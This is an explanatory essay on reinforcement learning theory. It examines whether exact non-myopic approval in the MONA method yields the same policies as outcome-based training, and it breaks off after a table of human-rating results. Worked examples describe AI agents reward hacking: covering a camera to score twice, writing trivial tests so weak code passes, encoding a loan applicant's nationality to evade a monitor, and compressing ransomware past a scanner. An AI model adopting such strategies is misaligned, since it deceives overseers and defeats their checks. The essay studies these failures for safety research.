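# Whether accurate non-myopic approval is equivalent to outcome-based optimization

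## The two ways of training an agent, and the question about them

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards to train an agent, a program that acts step by step in some environment. Training normally credits an action with the rewards that arrive after it, so an agent can learn to play an opening move because of a win forty moves later. In one proposal for safer training, an overseer (a person, a model or a fixed procedure) instead scores each action when the agent takes it, and later events don't change the score. The score includes a judgement of how much good the action will do in the long run. If that judgement were exactly right, would the agent behave just as ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes would have taught it to? And if so, does the proposal make training safer only because of what the overseer fails to foresee?

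### States, rewards and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes the problem as a loop. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* s, and picks an *action* a. The environment then produces a number, the *reward* r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's rule for picking actions from states is its *policy*, π. Many tasks fall into *episodes*, such as single games or trips through a maze, which end in a terminal state and then restart. Sutton and Barto require a state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Two situations that differ only in whether somebody has covered a camera are therefore different states if the camera matters later.

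The agent's aim is a high total, not a high next reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* from step t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts as 0.86. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, which is not a problem when episodes have a known length. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely "myopic".

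Chance affects what follows an action, so comparisons between actions use averages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has the two standard ones in compact form, where E stands for the average over everything that might happen:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ], starting from state s and following π

Q^π(s,a) = E[Gₜ], starting from state s, taking action a, and following π after that

The first is the *state value* and the second is the *action value*. They differ only in the first move, which the action value fixes in advance. The policy π in the second formula is the *continuation policy*. The same action can be excellent if the agent follows it up well and worthless if the agent does not. When the continuation policy is the best one available, we write the action value as Q*(s,a).

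### Outcome-based and myopic objectives

Ordinary, or *outcome-based*, reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks, in every state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. *Myopic optimization* keeps the first term and deletes the second. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put an overseer's judgement where the deleted term used to be. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Up to notation, their three objectives are these:

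| Training | The action it favours in state s |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | the a with the highest r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)] |
| Myopic, without approval | the a with the highest r(s,a) |
| Myopic, with approval | the a with the highest M(s,a) = r(s,a) + A(s,a) |

Myopic training without approval is of little use for most tasks. For example, a robot might receive a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lose 0.01 on every step. Until the final push, every available action gets the same −0.01, so training on immediate reward reinforces a step towards the box no more than a step away from it.

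The missing foresight comes from A(s,a), the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The *approval function*, M(s,a), is the overseer's whole score, including immediate reward, and approval is *non-myopic* when it contains an estimate of this kind. In *MONA*, a plain-language post about the paper, three of its authors (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah) call foresight from such an estimate "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", which comes from adding up the rewards that actually arrive later.

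They also concede that people who do reinforcement learning "properly" do not generally put foresight into the reward. Sutton and Barto's reason is that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve and leave open how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Approval deliberately goes against this advice, because the overseer approves of a capture as a means to winning and can be wrong about whether it helps.

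Approval differs from other rewards in that the overseer may not base the score on the action's actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues allow many other ways to inform the score. The agent can explain why its action is a good idea, and the overseer can consult a language model, open a prediction market or put thousands of hours of research into a single score.

Scoring each step does not by itself make training myopic. In process supervision, an older technique, developers also grade an agent's individual steps, but they often use ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up the grades over the episode. The agent then has a reason to act now in ways that earn better grades later. In their experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues gave both forms of training the same step-by-step scores and changed only how far back a score could count toward earlier actions. That distance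 is the *optimization horizon*, h. At h = 1 training is fully myopic, and at h equal to the length of the episode it is ordinary reinforcement learning. A horizon removes distant rewards from the objective altogether, whereas a low discount factor only shrinks them. To get h = 1 with a neural network, the team cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes before the usual update.

Myopia in this sense is a property of the training procedure. An agent trained one step at a time may still act coherently over many steps, much as a language model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph.

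### Measured reward and intended value

All of these objectives take r(s,a) as given. It is the *measured reward*, the number that the training process records, and it may be wrong. The *intended value* is how good the result is by the designer's own standards. The two are easy to match in chess because the goal is to win. Farquhar and colleagues consider it hard to specify a reward that matches the designer's intention for an open-ended conversation or an errand that an agent carries out on a computer. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent earns a high measured reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it.

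Their paper distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action gets a high reward. A familiar example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe because users rate such answers well. In a multi-step hack, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, and it needs at least two of those steps, neither of which is enough alone.

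In one of their test environments, an agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends mostly on the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. The agent can therefore score very well without solving the problem if it writes ten copies of one trivial test and then code that handles only that case. Both steps are needed, because good code would still solve the problem after trivial tests, and the code for the trivial case would fail good tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent this combination. Under myopic training, the reward for the code is never credited to the choice of tests, so the agent has no incentive to write weak tests to make the second step easier.

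Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not prevent single-step hacks. They defend it because they judge one step easier to evaluate than a long plan. A plan gives the agent more options, its early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and it can lead to situations no human has encountered. The designer also has some control over what counts as a step, such as a single turn of dialogue or a single request to a website, and they advise keeping it small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

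Unfamiliar strategies can be good. In the second game of the match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer scoring the move when it was played could not have seen how good it was, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would have had difficulty finding it. In Go, missing such a move is purely a drawback, because the measured reward for winning is also the intended value. Where the reward may be wrong, a strange strategy with a high measured return could be a discovery or a hack, and a human observer may be unable to tell which.

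### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea is about a decade older than the method. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action they expect an overseer to rate most highly after careful thought, rather than pursuing goals of their own. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a conceptual target similar to their own, which they set out to formalize and test. They also cite research on learning from human trainers, which found that people's feedback often already takes future consequences into account and that an agent can optimize it myopically, though that research was not about reward hacking.

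Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued against the myopic half of the scheme in a 2020 essay, "Arguments against myopic training". The essay introduced the equivalence in question by claiming that for a given approval function, one can write a reward function that favours the same behaviour, and vice versa. If they are equivalent, it is unclear what the overseer gains from the hard work of predicting consequences instead of waiting to see them.

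Farquhar and colleagues released MONA in January 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They prove one direction of the equivalence as a theorem about ideal approval, and report experiments in which imperfect approval avoided hacks that ordinary training produced. Heath (2026) followed up on one of the paper's tasks in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replacing the exact approval with learned classifiers.

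### A camera and two boxes

That task, Camera Dropbox, is the simplest of MONA's three environments, and Farquhar and colleagues based it on a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 on each step. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can then drop both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. The designers' scale subtracts 1 for the second box instead of adding 1.

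A simplified, made-up example based on that task makes the argument easier to follow with numbers. The agent makes choices in only two states, the start S and a state K in which something blocks the camera. Nothing depends on chance, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

| State | Action | Measured reward | Intended value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Push: put one box in the hole | 0.99 | 0.99 | episode ends |
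| S | Detour: take an unfamiliar route | 1.50 | 1.50 | episode ends |
| S | Block: cover the camera | −0.01 | −0.01 | leads to K |
| K | Finish once | 0.99 | 0.99 | episode ends |
| K | Score twice | 1.98 | −1.00 | episode ends |

Each row treats several of the agent's moves on the grid as one action. Push is the behaviour the original task's designers intended. Detour has no counterpart in that task and represents an option like AlphaGo's 37th move, which looks odd but is better. The −1.00 for scoring twice is also invented. In the original, the second box only cancels the first, while here the hack does definite harm.

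Block followed by Score twice is a multi-step hack in the sense defined above. Covering the camera on its own reduces the reward by 0.01, but the agent must cover it before it can score twice.

The two scores agree on every action except Score twice, which is available only at K. An overseer scoring Block at S must therefore assume something about what the agent will do next. If the agent will finish once, Block is worth −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98 on either scale, slightly less than Push. If the agent will score twice, Block's value depends on whether the overseer is trying to predict the measured reward or the intended value.

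## Why exact approval gives the same policy as training on outcomes

Suppose the overseer predicts the measured reward without error and assumes the agent will act to maximize it after the action being scored. The score is then the optimal action value, M(s,a) = Q*(s,a). An agent that takes the highest-scored action at each step will follow a policy that no outcome-based training could improve on.

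### Approval that assumes the best continuation

Let V*(s) be the highest expected total that any policy can earn from state s. Then

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = the highest Q*(s,a) among the available actions

Together, these lines form the *Bellman optimality equation*. They hold because the best plan from s is a first action followed by the best plan from wherever that action leads.

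We can check that a myopic agent with M = Q* earns V*(s) by working backwards through an episode. In a state where every action ends the episode, the score is just the immediate reward, so the agent takes the largest reward available. One step earlier, the score is the immediate reward plus the most the agent could earn afterwards. The agent will earn that amount because, as just shown, it acts optimally from there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step back to the start of the episode, so one-step training loses no reward, because each score already includes the later rewards.

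In Theorem C.3 of the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA returns a policy that is optimal for the original task when approval is ideal, meaning that it equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy. The proof is short because adding this approval to the immediate reward turns the myopic objective into the Bellman equation. They call the result an "existence proof". It shows that good enough approval can make up for all the performance that short-sighted optimization would otherwise lose on any task.

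In the camera example, the scores at K are 0.99 for Finish once and 1.98 for Score twice, so V*(K) = 1.98. At S, Push scores 0.99, Detour scores 1.50 and Block scores −0.01 + 1.98 = 1.97. The agent covers the camera and then scores twice. It collects a measured reward of 1.97 for behaviour with an intended value of −1.01. An overseer with perfect foresight has taught a two-step hack to an agent that optimizes one step at a time. (Farquhar and colleagues saw no such hack in Camera Dropbox under MONA with exact approval, because they computed the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box.)

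Outcome-based training reaches the same 1.97 in more steps. One method is *value iteration*, which Farquhar and colleagues used for their main Camera Dropbox experiments. It starts by giving every state a value of 0. Each pass then replaces a state's value with the highest available sum of immediate reward and next-state value. After one pass in the example, K is worth 1.98 and S is worth 1.50, which is the immediate reward for Detour and the highest available at S. Block's value rises above Detour's only on the second pass, when the 1.98 at K counts towards it, whereas one pass is enough with Q* as the approval function.

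The scores need not equal Q* exactly. Block would still rank first at S with any score above 1.50. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) has a general proposition about when training on step-level scores preserves the actions that are best for the outcome. It identifies two ways to lose them, reversals and ties. In a reversal, a worse action outranks the best one, so training favours the worse action. In a tie for first place, training may settle on either action.

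Ties can occur even with exact scores. In a task with no discounting and no penalty for delay, a wasted move scores as high as a useful one as long as there is time to spare. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with language models that solve mathematics problems. They scored each step of a solution by how likely another model was to reach the right answer from there. When that other model was very capable, it could succeed just as well after a step that only restated the question. Training on these scores produced models that rephrased the question and never solved it. In Camera Dropbox, the penalty of 0.01 per step breaks such ties.

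The equivalence also depends on optimizing Q* at horizon 1. Each score already includes the future, so adding scores over an episode counts later rewards more than once. Suppose Score twice were unavailable. Block would then have an optimal action value of 0.98, the lowest at S. But an agent trained to maximize the sum of its scores would prefer Block, because it would get 0.98 for blocking and 0.99 for finishing, a total of 1.97, compared with 1.50 for Detour. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that using action values as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning can produce suboptimal policies.

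### Approval that assumes a fixed expert takes over

A human overseer may find it easier to forecast how things would go if a competent person took over after the agent's action. If μ is that person's policy, an exact forecast is Q^μ(s,a), and the myopic agent picks the action that maximizes it.

Theorem C.4 in the MONA paper guarantees that the resulting policy π does at least as well as the expert from every state. Farquhar and colleagues derive it from the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result whose proof starts from

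V^μ(s) ≤ Q^μ(s,π(s)) = r(s,π(s)) + γ E[V^μ(s′)]

The inequality holds because no action, including the expert's own choice, has a higher action value than π(s). On the right, V^μ(s′) is the value when the expert acts from the next state on. The same inequality applies in that state, so using π there as well cannot lower the total. Once π has replaced μ at every later step, the right-hand side is V^π(s). Flemming's *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (2024) gives proofs on this subject that are missing from Sutton and Barto's textbook.

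Suppose the expert in the example does what the designers intended, choosing Push at S and Finish at K, and so earns 0.99. Push then scores 0.99, Detour scores 1.50, and Block now scores 0.98. The agent takes the detour and beats the expert by 0.51. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with training an agent to imitate the expert, which can at best match the expert. They describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement and MONA as a "1-step" improvement, and see this as an advantage of MONA for building systems that surpass people.

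The hack disappears because it requires the agent to depart from the expert's behaviour twice, while each score assumes that the expert takes over after one departure. Covering the camera is pointless if the expert will then finish only once. The agent would still score twice at K, where that action has a score of 1.98, but nothing leads it to K.

This protection is not complete. If covering the camera happened to add 0.02 to the score instead of subtracting 0.01, and Detour were unavailable, Block would score 1.01, more than Push. The agent would then reach K and score twice, although no score had counted both steps together. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which prevents them from proving that myopic optimization rules out a definite class of hacks. They consider it much less dangerous than optimization that searches for hacks, because an agent is unlikely to stumble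 on a long, deceptive strategy whose early steps are attractive for other reasons.

With a fixed expert μ, myopic training generally falls short of the outcome-based optimum, even if the overseer predicts the expert's behaviour exactly. The expert's value functions would be enough to find the optimum if training used a longer horizon. The *advantage* of an action under μ is Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s), or how much better the action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state. By the *performance difference lemma*, the sum of an agent's advantages under μ over an episode equals, on average, the agent's total reward minus the expert's. Maximizing this sum therefore also maximizes the total reward. From this, Jia and colleagues show that the advantages under any policy, however poor, can serve as step rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning without changing which policy is optimal.

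In the example, Detour has an advantage of 0.51. Block has −0.01 and Score twice has 0.99, so the hack totals 0.98. An agent trained on these numbers at horizon 1 takes the detour, while an agent trained on them over the whole episode covers the camera.

### Approval that predicts the agent's own behaviour

The overseer can also predict what the agent itself will do next under its current policy π, and update the prediction as the agent learns. Exact approval is then Q^π(s,a), which changes during training. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be right for an overseer to assume the agent will carry on when predicting how useful an action is. They think it is safer to ask whether the action would help the overseer finish the task, but probably too restrictive.

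If training fully adopts the best-scored actions before each new forecast, the procedure is *policy iteration*. Every round is an improvement of the kind in Theorem C.4, with the agent's previous policy in the role of the expert. Starting from the designers' intended behaviour, the example goes as follows:

| Round | Agent's current choice at K | Push | Detour | Block | New choice at S | New choice at K |
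|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish once | 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.98 | Detour | Score twice |
| 2 | Score twice | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.97 | Block | Score twice |
| 3 | Score twice | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.97 | Block | Score twice |

The first round produces the same policy as a fixed expert. In the second, the overseer correctly predicts that the agent would now score twice if it reached K, so it rates Block highly. The agent therefore learns the two-step hack through a sequence of one-step improvements. The third round changes nothing because no available action is rated higher than the one the agent already takes, which means the policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. Policy iteration must eventually reach such a policy in any finite task, since there are only finitely many policies that pick one action per state.

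### Why each training update matches as well

Neural networks do not usually switch to the best-scored action all at once. In *policy gradient* methods, the policy gives each action a probability, and training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, a little at a time in the direction that increases expected reward. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that this direction is

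∂J/∂θ = Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ [∂π(a|s)/∂θ] Q^π(s,a)

J is the expected total reward from the start of an episode. The weight d^π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the current policy, with later visits discounted if γ is below 1. π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

There is no further term for the way a change in the policy leads the agent into different states. When θ changes, the value of a state changes for two reasons. The agent's choice in that state changes, and so does the value of what follows. The immediate reward for a given action does not depend on θ, so the second effect is the change in value of the next state. That change consists of the same two effects, and so on to the end of the episode. If we keep expanding the second effect, the only terms left are changes in the choice at each state, multiplied by the action values there.

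Compare this with a myopic objective. The overseer gives scores M(s,a) in states that the agent visits with weights d(s), and training tries to increase the average score:

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) M(s,a)

If d and M stay fixed while we differentiate, the gradient is

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [∂π(a|s)/∂θ] M(s,a)

The two expressions are identical when d = d^π and M = Q^π. The gradient of the long-term objective is already a sum of one-step terms, and the action values in those terms include expected future rewards.

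The camera example shows the match in numbers. Leave out Detour for simplicity. Let the agent block with probability p and push otherwise, and at K let it score twice with probability q. Its expected total is

J = 0.99(1 − p) + p(0.98 + 0.99q)

J changes at a rate of −0.01 + 0.99q as p increases and 0.99p as q increases. The overseer's scores give the same two rates. At S, Block scores 0.98 + 0.99q and Push scores 0.99, so Block's lead is −0.01 + 0.99q. At K, Score twice leads by 0.99, and weighting this by the fraction p of episodes that reach K gives 0.99p. Both forms of training therefore discourage blocking when the agent chooses Score twice at K less than about 1% of the time, and encourage it above that rate.

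The updates match only if the training states come from the agent's current behaviour. If p is 0.1, the update for q should be 0.099, but it would be 0.99 if the overseer scored the agent at K as often as at S. For an agent with separate parameters for each state, this difference affects only the speed of learning. In a neural network, the same parameters influence many states, so weighting the states differently can change the direction of the update. MONA meets this condition because its one-step episodes come from the agent's own recorded behaviour.

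Approval must also stay fixed while the training algorithm differentiates. Q^π depends on what the agent will do later, and therefore on θ. An algorithm that differentiated through this dependence would count the effect of q twice, once through Block's score at S and once through the scores at K, giving 1.98p instead of 0.99p. Scores from a human overseer avoid this problem because the algorithm receives them as plain numbers, which the overseer revises only between updates.

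The remaining condition, that the values be exact, is somewhat stronger than necessary. Sutton and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the expected update unchanged, because the action probabilities sum to 1. The overseer can therefore give advantages instead of action values. They also prove that a learned approximation of Q^π can yield the exact gradient if its errors are orthogonal to every direction in which the policy can change. This requires a particular form of approximation fitted to data from the current policy, and there is no reason to expect a general-purpose overseer to meet that requirement.

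*Actor-critic* methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a learned estimate of its values, the critic. *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) describes the usual kind of critic as "bootstrapping", meaning it learns partly from its own estimates for later states. An overseer with exact forecasts of Q^π can replace the critic without having to learn from rewards. Given the conditions above, both give the same expected update, so the equivalence holds at each step of training as well as at the end point. With a neural network, that end point may be only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

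Approval based on Q* does not have this property. Approval for Block is 0.98 higher than for Push from the start, whatever q is. The agent therefore learns to cover the camera before it has learned to take advantage of the covered camera. If it later learns to score twice, it still ends up with the optimal policy. An agent that could never manage the second box would keep covering the camera and earn 0.98 per episode, slightly less than it would get by pushing. Ordinary outcome-based training would avoid that mistake, because the agent would never receive the high reward.

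### Variance, sample cost and credit assignment

Exact approval and ordinary training can have the same expected update but use very different data. Ordinary training has no access to Q^π(s,a), so the simplest methods use the return the agent got after the action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) justifies this by noting that the two are equal on average. But a single return can be far from that average. If q is 0.5, blocking the camera leads to a total of 0.98 in half of all episodes and 1.97 in the other half, while exact approval is 1.475 every time. Longer episodes add more of this random variation. Sutton and colleagues report that REINFORCE, the best-known method based on raw returns, learns much more slowly than methods that use value functions. An agent with exact approval should therefore need fewer episodes, although it still has to visit states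 and try actions.

Outcome-based training also has to work out which actions deserve credit for a result. A common approach with language models does this very crudely. In the outcome-based version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model writes several answers to a question and a reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, divides by its standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token (roughly, every word fragment) of the answer. A useless step in a good answer therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one, and the useful steps stand out only over many answers. Under non-myopic approval, the overseer works out how much credit each action deserves.

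How much data such help can save depends on what the overseer supplies. Jia and colleagues compared learning from stored episodes that have a reward for every step with learning from episodes that have only a total. They proved that, if the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough, learning from totals needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the episode's length. This goes against the common belief that feedback on each step is fundamentally more informative. But the step rewards in their comparison are only the pieces of the total, whereas an overseer who gives Q* has also worked out what to do next in every situation, which is most of the problem.

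In practice, it matters whose future behaviour the scores assume. Setlur and colleagues added step-level advantages to the outcome reward when training language models on mathematics. If the advantages come from the model's own current policy, they don't change the direction of the expected update, because a standard policy gradient already contains them. With advantages from a different model, training needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards alone and ended with accuracy more than 6% higher. Scores from a 2-billion-parameter model worked better than scores from stronger models for training both that model and a 9-billion-parameter one, probably because a stronger model can recover from bad steps, so its scores don't distinguish them from good ones.

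This leaves the overseer with a lot of work. Setlur and colleagues consider it impractical to collect human labels for each step at scale, so they estimate the values automatically by having a model complete partial solutions many times. Farquhar and colleagues could compute exact values in Camera Dropbox because the grid has only sixteen cells and they know all its rules.

Heath tried to do without that knowledge in the same environment. He trained the agent with an approval signal equal to the difference between the predictions of two classifiers, which predict whether an action belongs to intended behaviour or to a hack. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval in the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. This comparison exaggerates the harm from imperfect approval, because Heath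 trained for 1,536 steps and the original experiments ran for about a million. Heath also attributes the low score to too little optimization, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would do with full training.

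## Accurate about what: the measured reward or what the designer wants

In the camera example, an overseer whose approval exactly matches the measured reward teaches the agent to cover the camera and score twice. If the approval instead exactly matches the intended value, the same myopic training leads to different behaviour. Whether accurate approval brings back the hacks of ordinary reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether it matches the measured reward or what the designer wants.

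### Two standards in the MONA paper

Farquhar and colleagues use both standards. In their theorem about ideal approval (Theorem C.3), they take the task's reward as given, whether or not it matches what the designer wants.

In Camera Dropbox, the *observed reward* pays for every box, while the *ideal reward* follows the designers' scale. The theorem says that approval that is ideal for either reward gives the same behaviour as ordinary training on that same reward. With the observed reward, the agent blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes, and with the ideal reward it pushes in one box. The equivalence does not apply to the Camera Dropbox experiment, which compares approval based on one reward with ordinary training on the other.

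They derived the "perfect foresight" approval from the desired behaviour by finding a policy that is optimal for the ideal reward and using its value function as the approval. The agent never received the ideal reward. They do not specify whether the value function adds up observed or ideal rewards, but the choice makes no difference here because the two rewards differ only for pushing in a second box, which the desired policy never does. It avoids this because a second box lowers the ideal reward by 1, more than the 0.50 that an agent can lose in step penalties over a whole 50-step episode.

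So "perfect foresight" in the experiment is quite different from "ideal" approval in the theorem. But the better standard alone was not enough to prevent the hack. Agents with the same approval still blocked the camera when trained over a long horizon.

### Three overseers and the camera

In the simplified camera example, three overseers might score the actions at S by different standards. A *reward forecaster* predicts the measured reward perfectly. An *intended-value forecaster* predicts the intended value perfectly, assuming that the agent will then do whatever is best by the designer's standards. A *stand-in* scores each action by how well she would finish the task if she took over after it.

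| Overseer | Push | Detour | Block | What the agent learns | Intended value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward forecaster | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.97 | Block, then Score twice | −1.01 |
| Intended-value forecaster | 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.98 | Detour | 1.50 |
| Stand-in | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.98 | Push | 0.99 |

A reward forecaster can lead an overseer to approve of hacking without intending to. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen in Loan Application, another of their test environments. An agent summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the team built the data so that decisions based on nationality earn the highest reward. The agent can hide the nationality in the tone of its summary and use it in the decision. Suppose the overseer opens a prediction market on how much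 reward a summary will lead to. Traders who notice the hidden signal will predict a high reward, and they have no reason to mention that nobody wanted the agent to earn it this way. The overseer then approves of the summary without understanding why it leads to a high reward.

The stand-in gives Block 0.98, as a fixed expert would, because she would finish only once. She gives Detour only 0.20 (a made-up number). The example treats Detour as one action, but it represents a series of moves, and she has to imagine taking over after the first. She does not know the route, so she expects to get lost. The agent therefore pushes the box as usual, which avoids the hack but is worth 0.51 less than the detour.

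The lost detour illustrates why Farquhar and colleagues think the stand-in's question is probably too restrictive. She could approve only of plans she could carry out in full, but people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced or executed. The paper's gridworld does not show how much value is lost this way, because it has no counterpart to Detour. A stand-in who knew how to push a box into the hole would give the same scores there as an overseer who forecasts intended value.

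The overseers can also differ at K, where the camera is already covered. If the intended-value forecaster decides the whole score, the action Score twice gets −1.00 there and the agent learns to finish once. But MONA usually adds the overseer's estimate of the future to the measured reward for the current step. Score twice then still gets 1.98 at K, and the agent avoids it only because nothing leads the agent to K.

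### Whether safety comes only from what the overseer fails to foresee

Critics of the method can argue that its safety depends on the overseer's ignorance, because an overseer who foresaw everything would teach the same hacks as ordinary training. On this view, any hack the agent doesn't learn must be one the overseer didn't foresee.

This is correct for an overseer who forecasts the measured reward. Suppose she thinks the agent will score twice at K with probability q, and finish once otherwise. Her score for Block is then 0.98 + 0.99q, which exceeds Detour's 1.50 once q is above about 53%. If the agent would in fact score twice, she avoids teaching the hack only if her estimate of q is too low to reach that threshold.

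An overseer who forecasts intended value with the same q gives Block a score of 0.98 − 1.99q. The score falls as she foresees the hack more clearly, reaching −1.01 when she is certain of it. Block ranks last at every value of q, so the agent avoids the hack even if she doesn't foresee it.

In other cases, the agent avoids a hack only because the overseer foresees it. In the earlier variation, covering the camera adds 0.02 and Detour is unavailable, so Block beats Push by 1.01 to 0.99 if the overseer expects the agent to finish once. But if she judges by intended value and thinks the chance that the agent will score twice is more than about 1%, she rates Block below Push and the agent never reaches K.

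The stand-in's protection against the hack has little to do with foresight. She may know that the agent could score twice, but she leaves this out of her score because she would not do it herself. Her ignorance does matter for Detour, because if somebody taught her the route, her score for it would rise to 1.50 while Block stayed at 0.98, and the agent would take the detour. Better foresight would then recover the pleasant surprise without bringing back the hack. The drawback of leaving out the agent's behaviour is that she would still prefer Block to Push in the variation above, even if she knew what the agent would do next.

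In their post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues say they want agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict. In the paper, they add the condition that people predict the plans to be *good*. A hack can fail either condition, because the overseer may not see where a step is leading, or may see it and disapprove. The critics' claim leaves out the second possibility.

Ngo replies that if the overseer can notice a hack and disapprove of it, a reward designer who can notice it equally well can penalize it in the reward function. In the camera example, the designer would change the measured reward for Score twice from 1.98 to −1.00. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then value K at 0.99 and Block at 0.98, and the agent would take the detour, as it does under the intended-value forecaster. The learned approval that Heath tested relies on this kind of knowledge,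 since he trained one of his two classifiers to recognize the hack. A designer with such a classifier could also use it to lower the reward for hacking in ordinary training.

Ngo's reply succeeds for hacks that somebody has foreseen, so any advantage approval has over an equally well-informed reward designer must come from hacks that nobody has foreseen. In a hypothetical example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that earns money through a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches the ransomware. If developers use the scanner's verdicts to train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from compression unless the overseer thinks that compressed code is more useful. Unlike the reward designer, she doesn't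 need to have foreseen that compression could evade the scanner.

Disapproval can be why an agent trained on approval avoids hacks, so the critics' claim is too strong as an explanation of that behavior. The claim is much closer to the truth about what approval adds for a developer who could put the same knowledge into a reward.

The comparison assumes that people notice as much when they write a reward function as when they oversee an agent. The designer has to cover every situation in advance, while an overseer judges a particular action in a particular situation. But people can also give rewards while they watch an agent, and it is then unclear whether their ratings express immediate reward, long-term merit or something else.

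### What human ratings track

Researchers have studied this mostly with simple games in which they told participants what the agent should achieve. The results show how people look ahead towards a known goal, but not whether they would notice that a measured reward differs from what a designer wants.

Some researchers have studied how far into the future an agent should add up the ratings it receives. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that nearly all developers of earlier systems had discounted human ratings heavily, using discount factors from 0 to 0.9. Factors below 0.9 are rare when a program supplies the reward. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its time steps were 5 milliseconds long, so a rating one second ahead counted only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

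Knox and Stone had people train a simulated robot to reach a goal in a maze of 30 cells, using one key for reward and another for punishment. The agents did best when they discounted later ratings heavily, and performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1, apparently because people praise more than they punish. If the ratings around a loop add up to a positive number, an agent that maximizes their sum can keep circling and never reach the goal, since reaching it ends the episode and the praise. Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits", and 86.6% of their trainers created at least one. A myopic agent does not have this problem because it treats each rating as a complete judgement of the action.

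This looks like evidence that people give action values when asked for rewards, but the trouble with long horizons in the original task came partly from the way episodes ended. In a second experiment, Knox and Stone changed the task so that an agent that reached the goal went back to the start and continued collecting ratings. Agents then performed well at every discount factor tested below 1, including 0.99. Far-sighted agents could also learn where the goal was instead of just the steps towards it, which helped them when the maze changed. Under myopic learning, by contrast, the trainer has to "micromanage" the agent, which is a drawback of non-myopic approval in general.

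A rating also depends on what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise). In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a long route, and the third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round, every dog took the long route. The table shows the average ratings of the first step in that round, and whether two simple theories would predict positive or negative ratings.

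| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating | Predicted sign if people compare with earlier behaviour | Predicted sign if people compare with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | positive | negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | zero | negative |
| Good | −10.8 | negative | negative |

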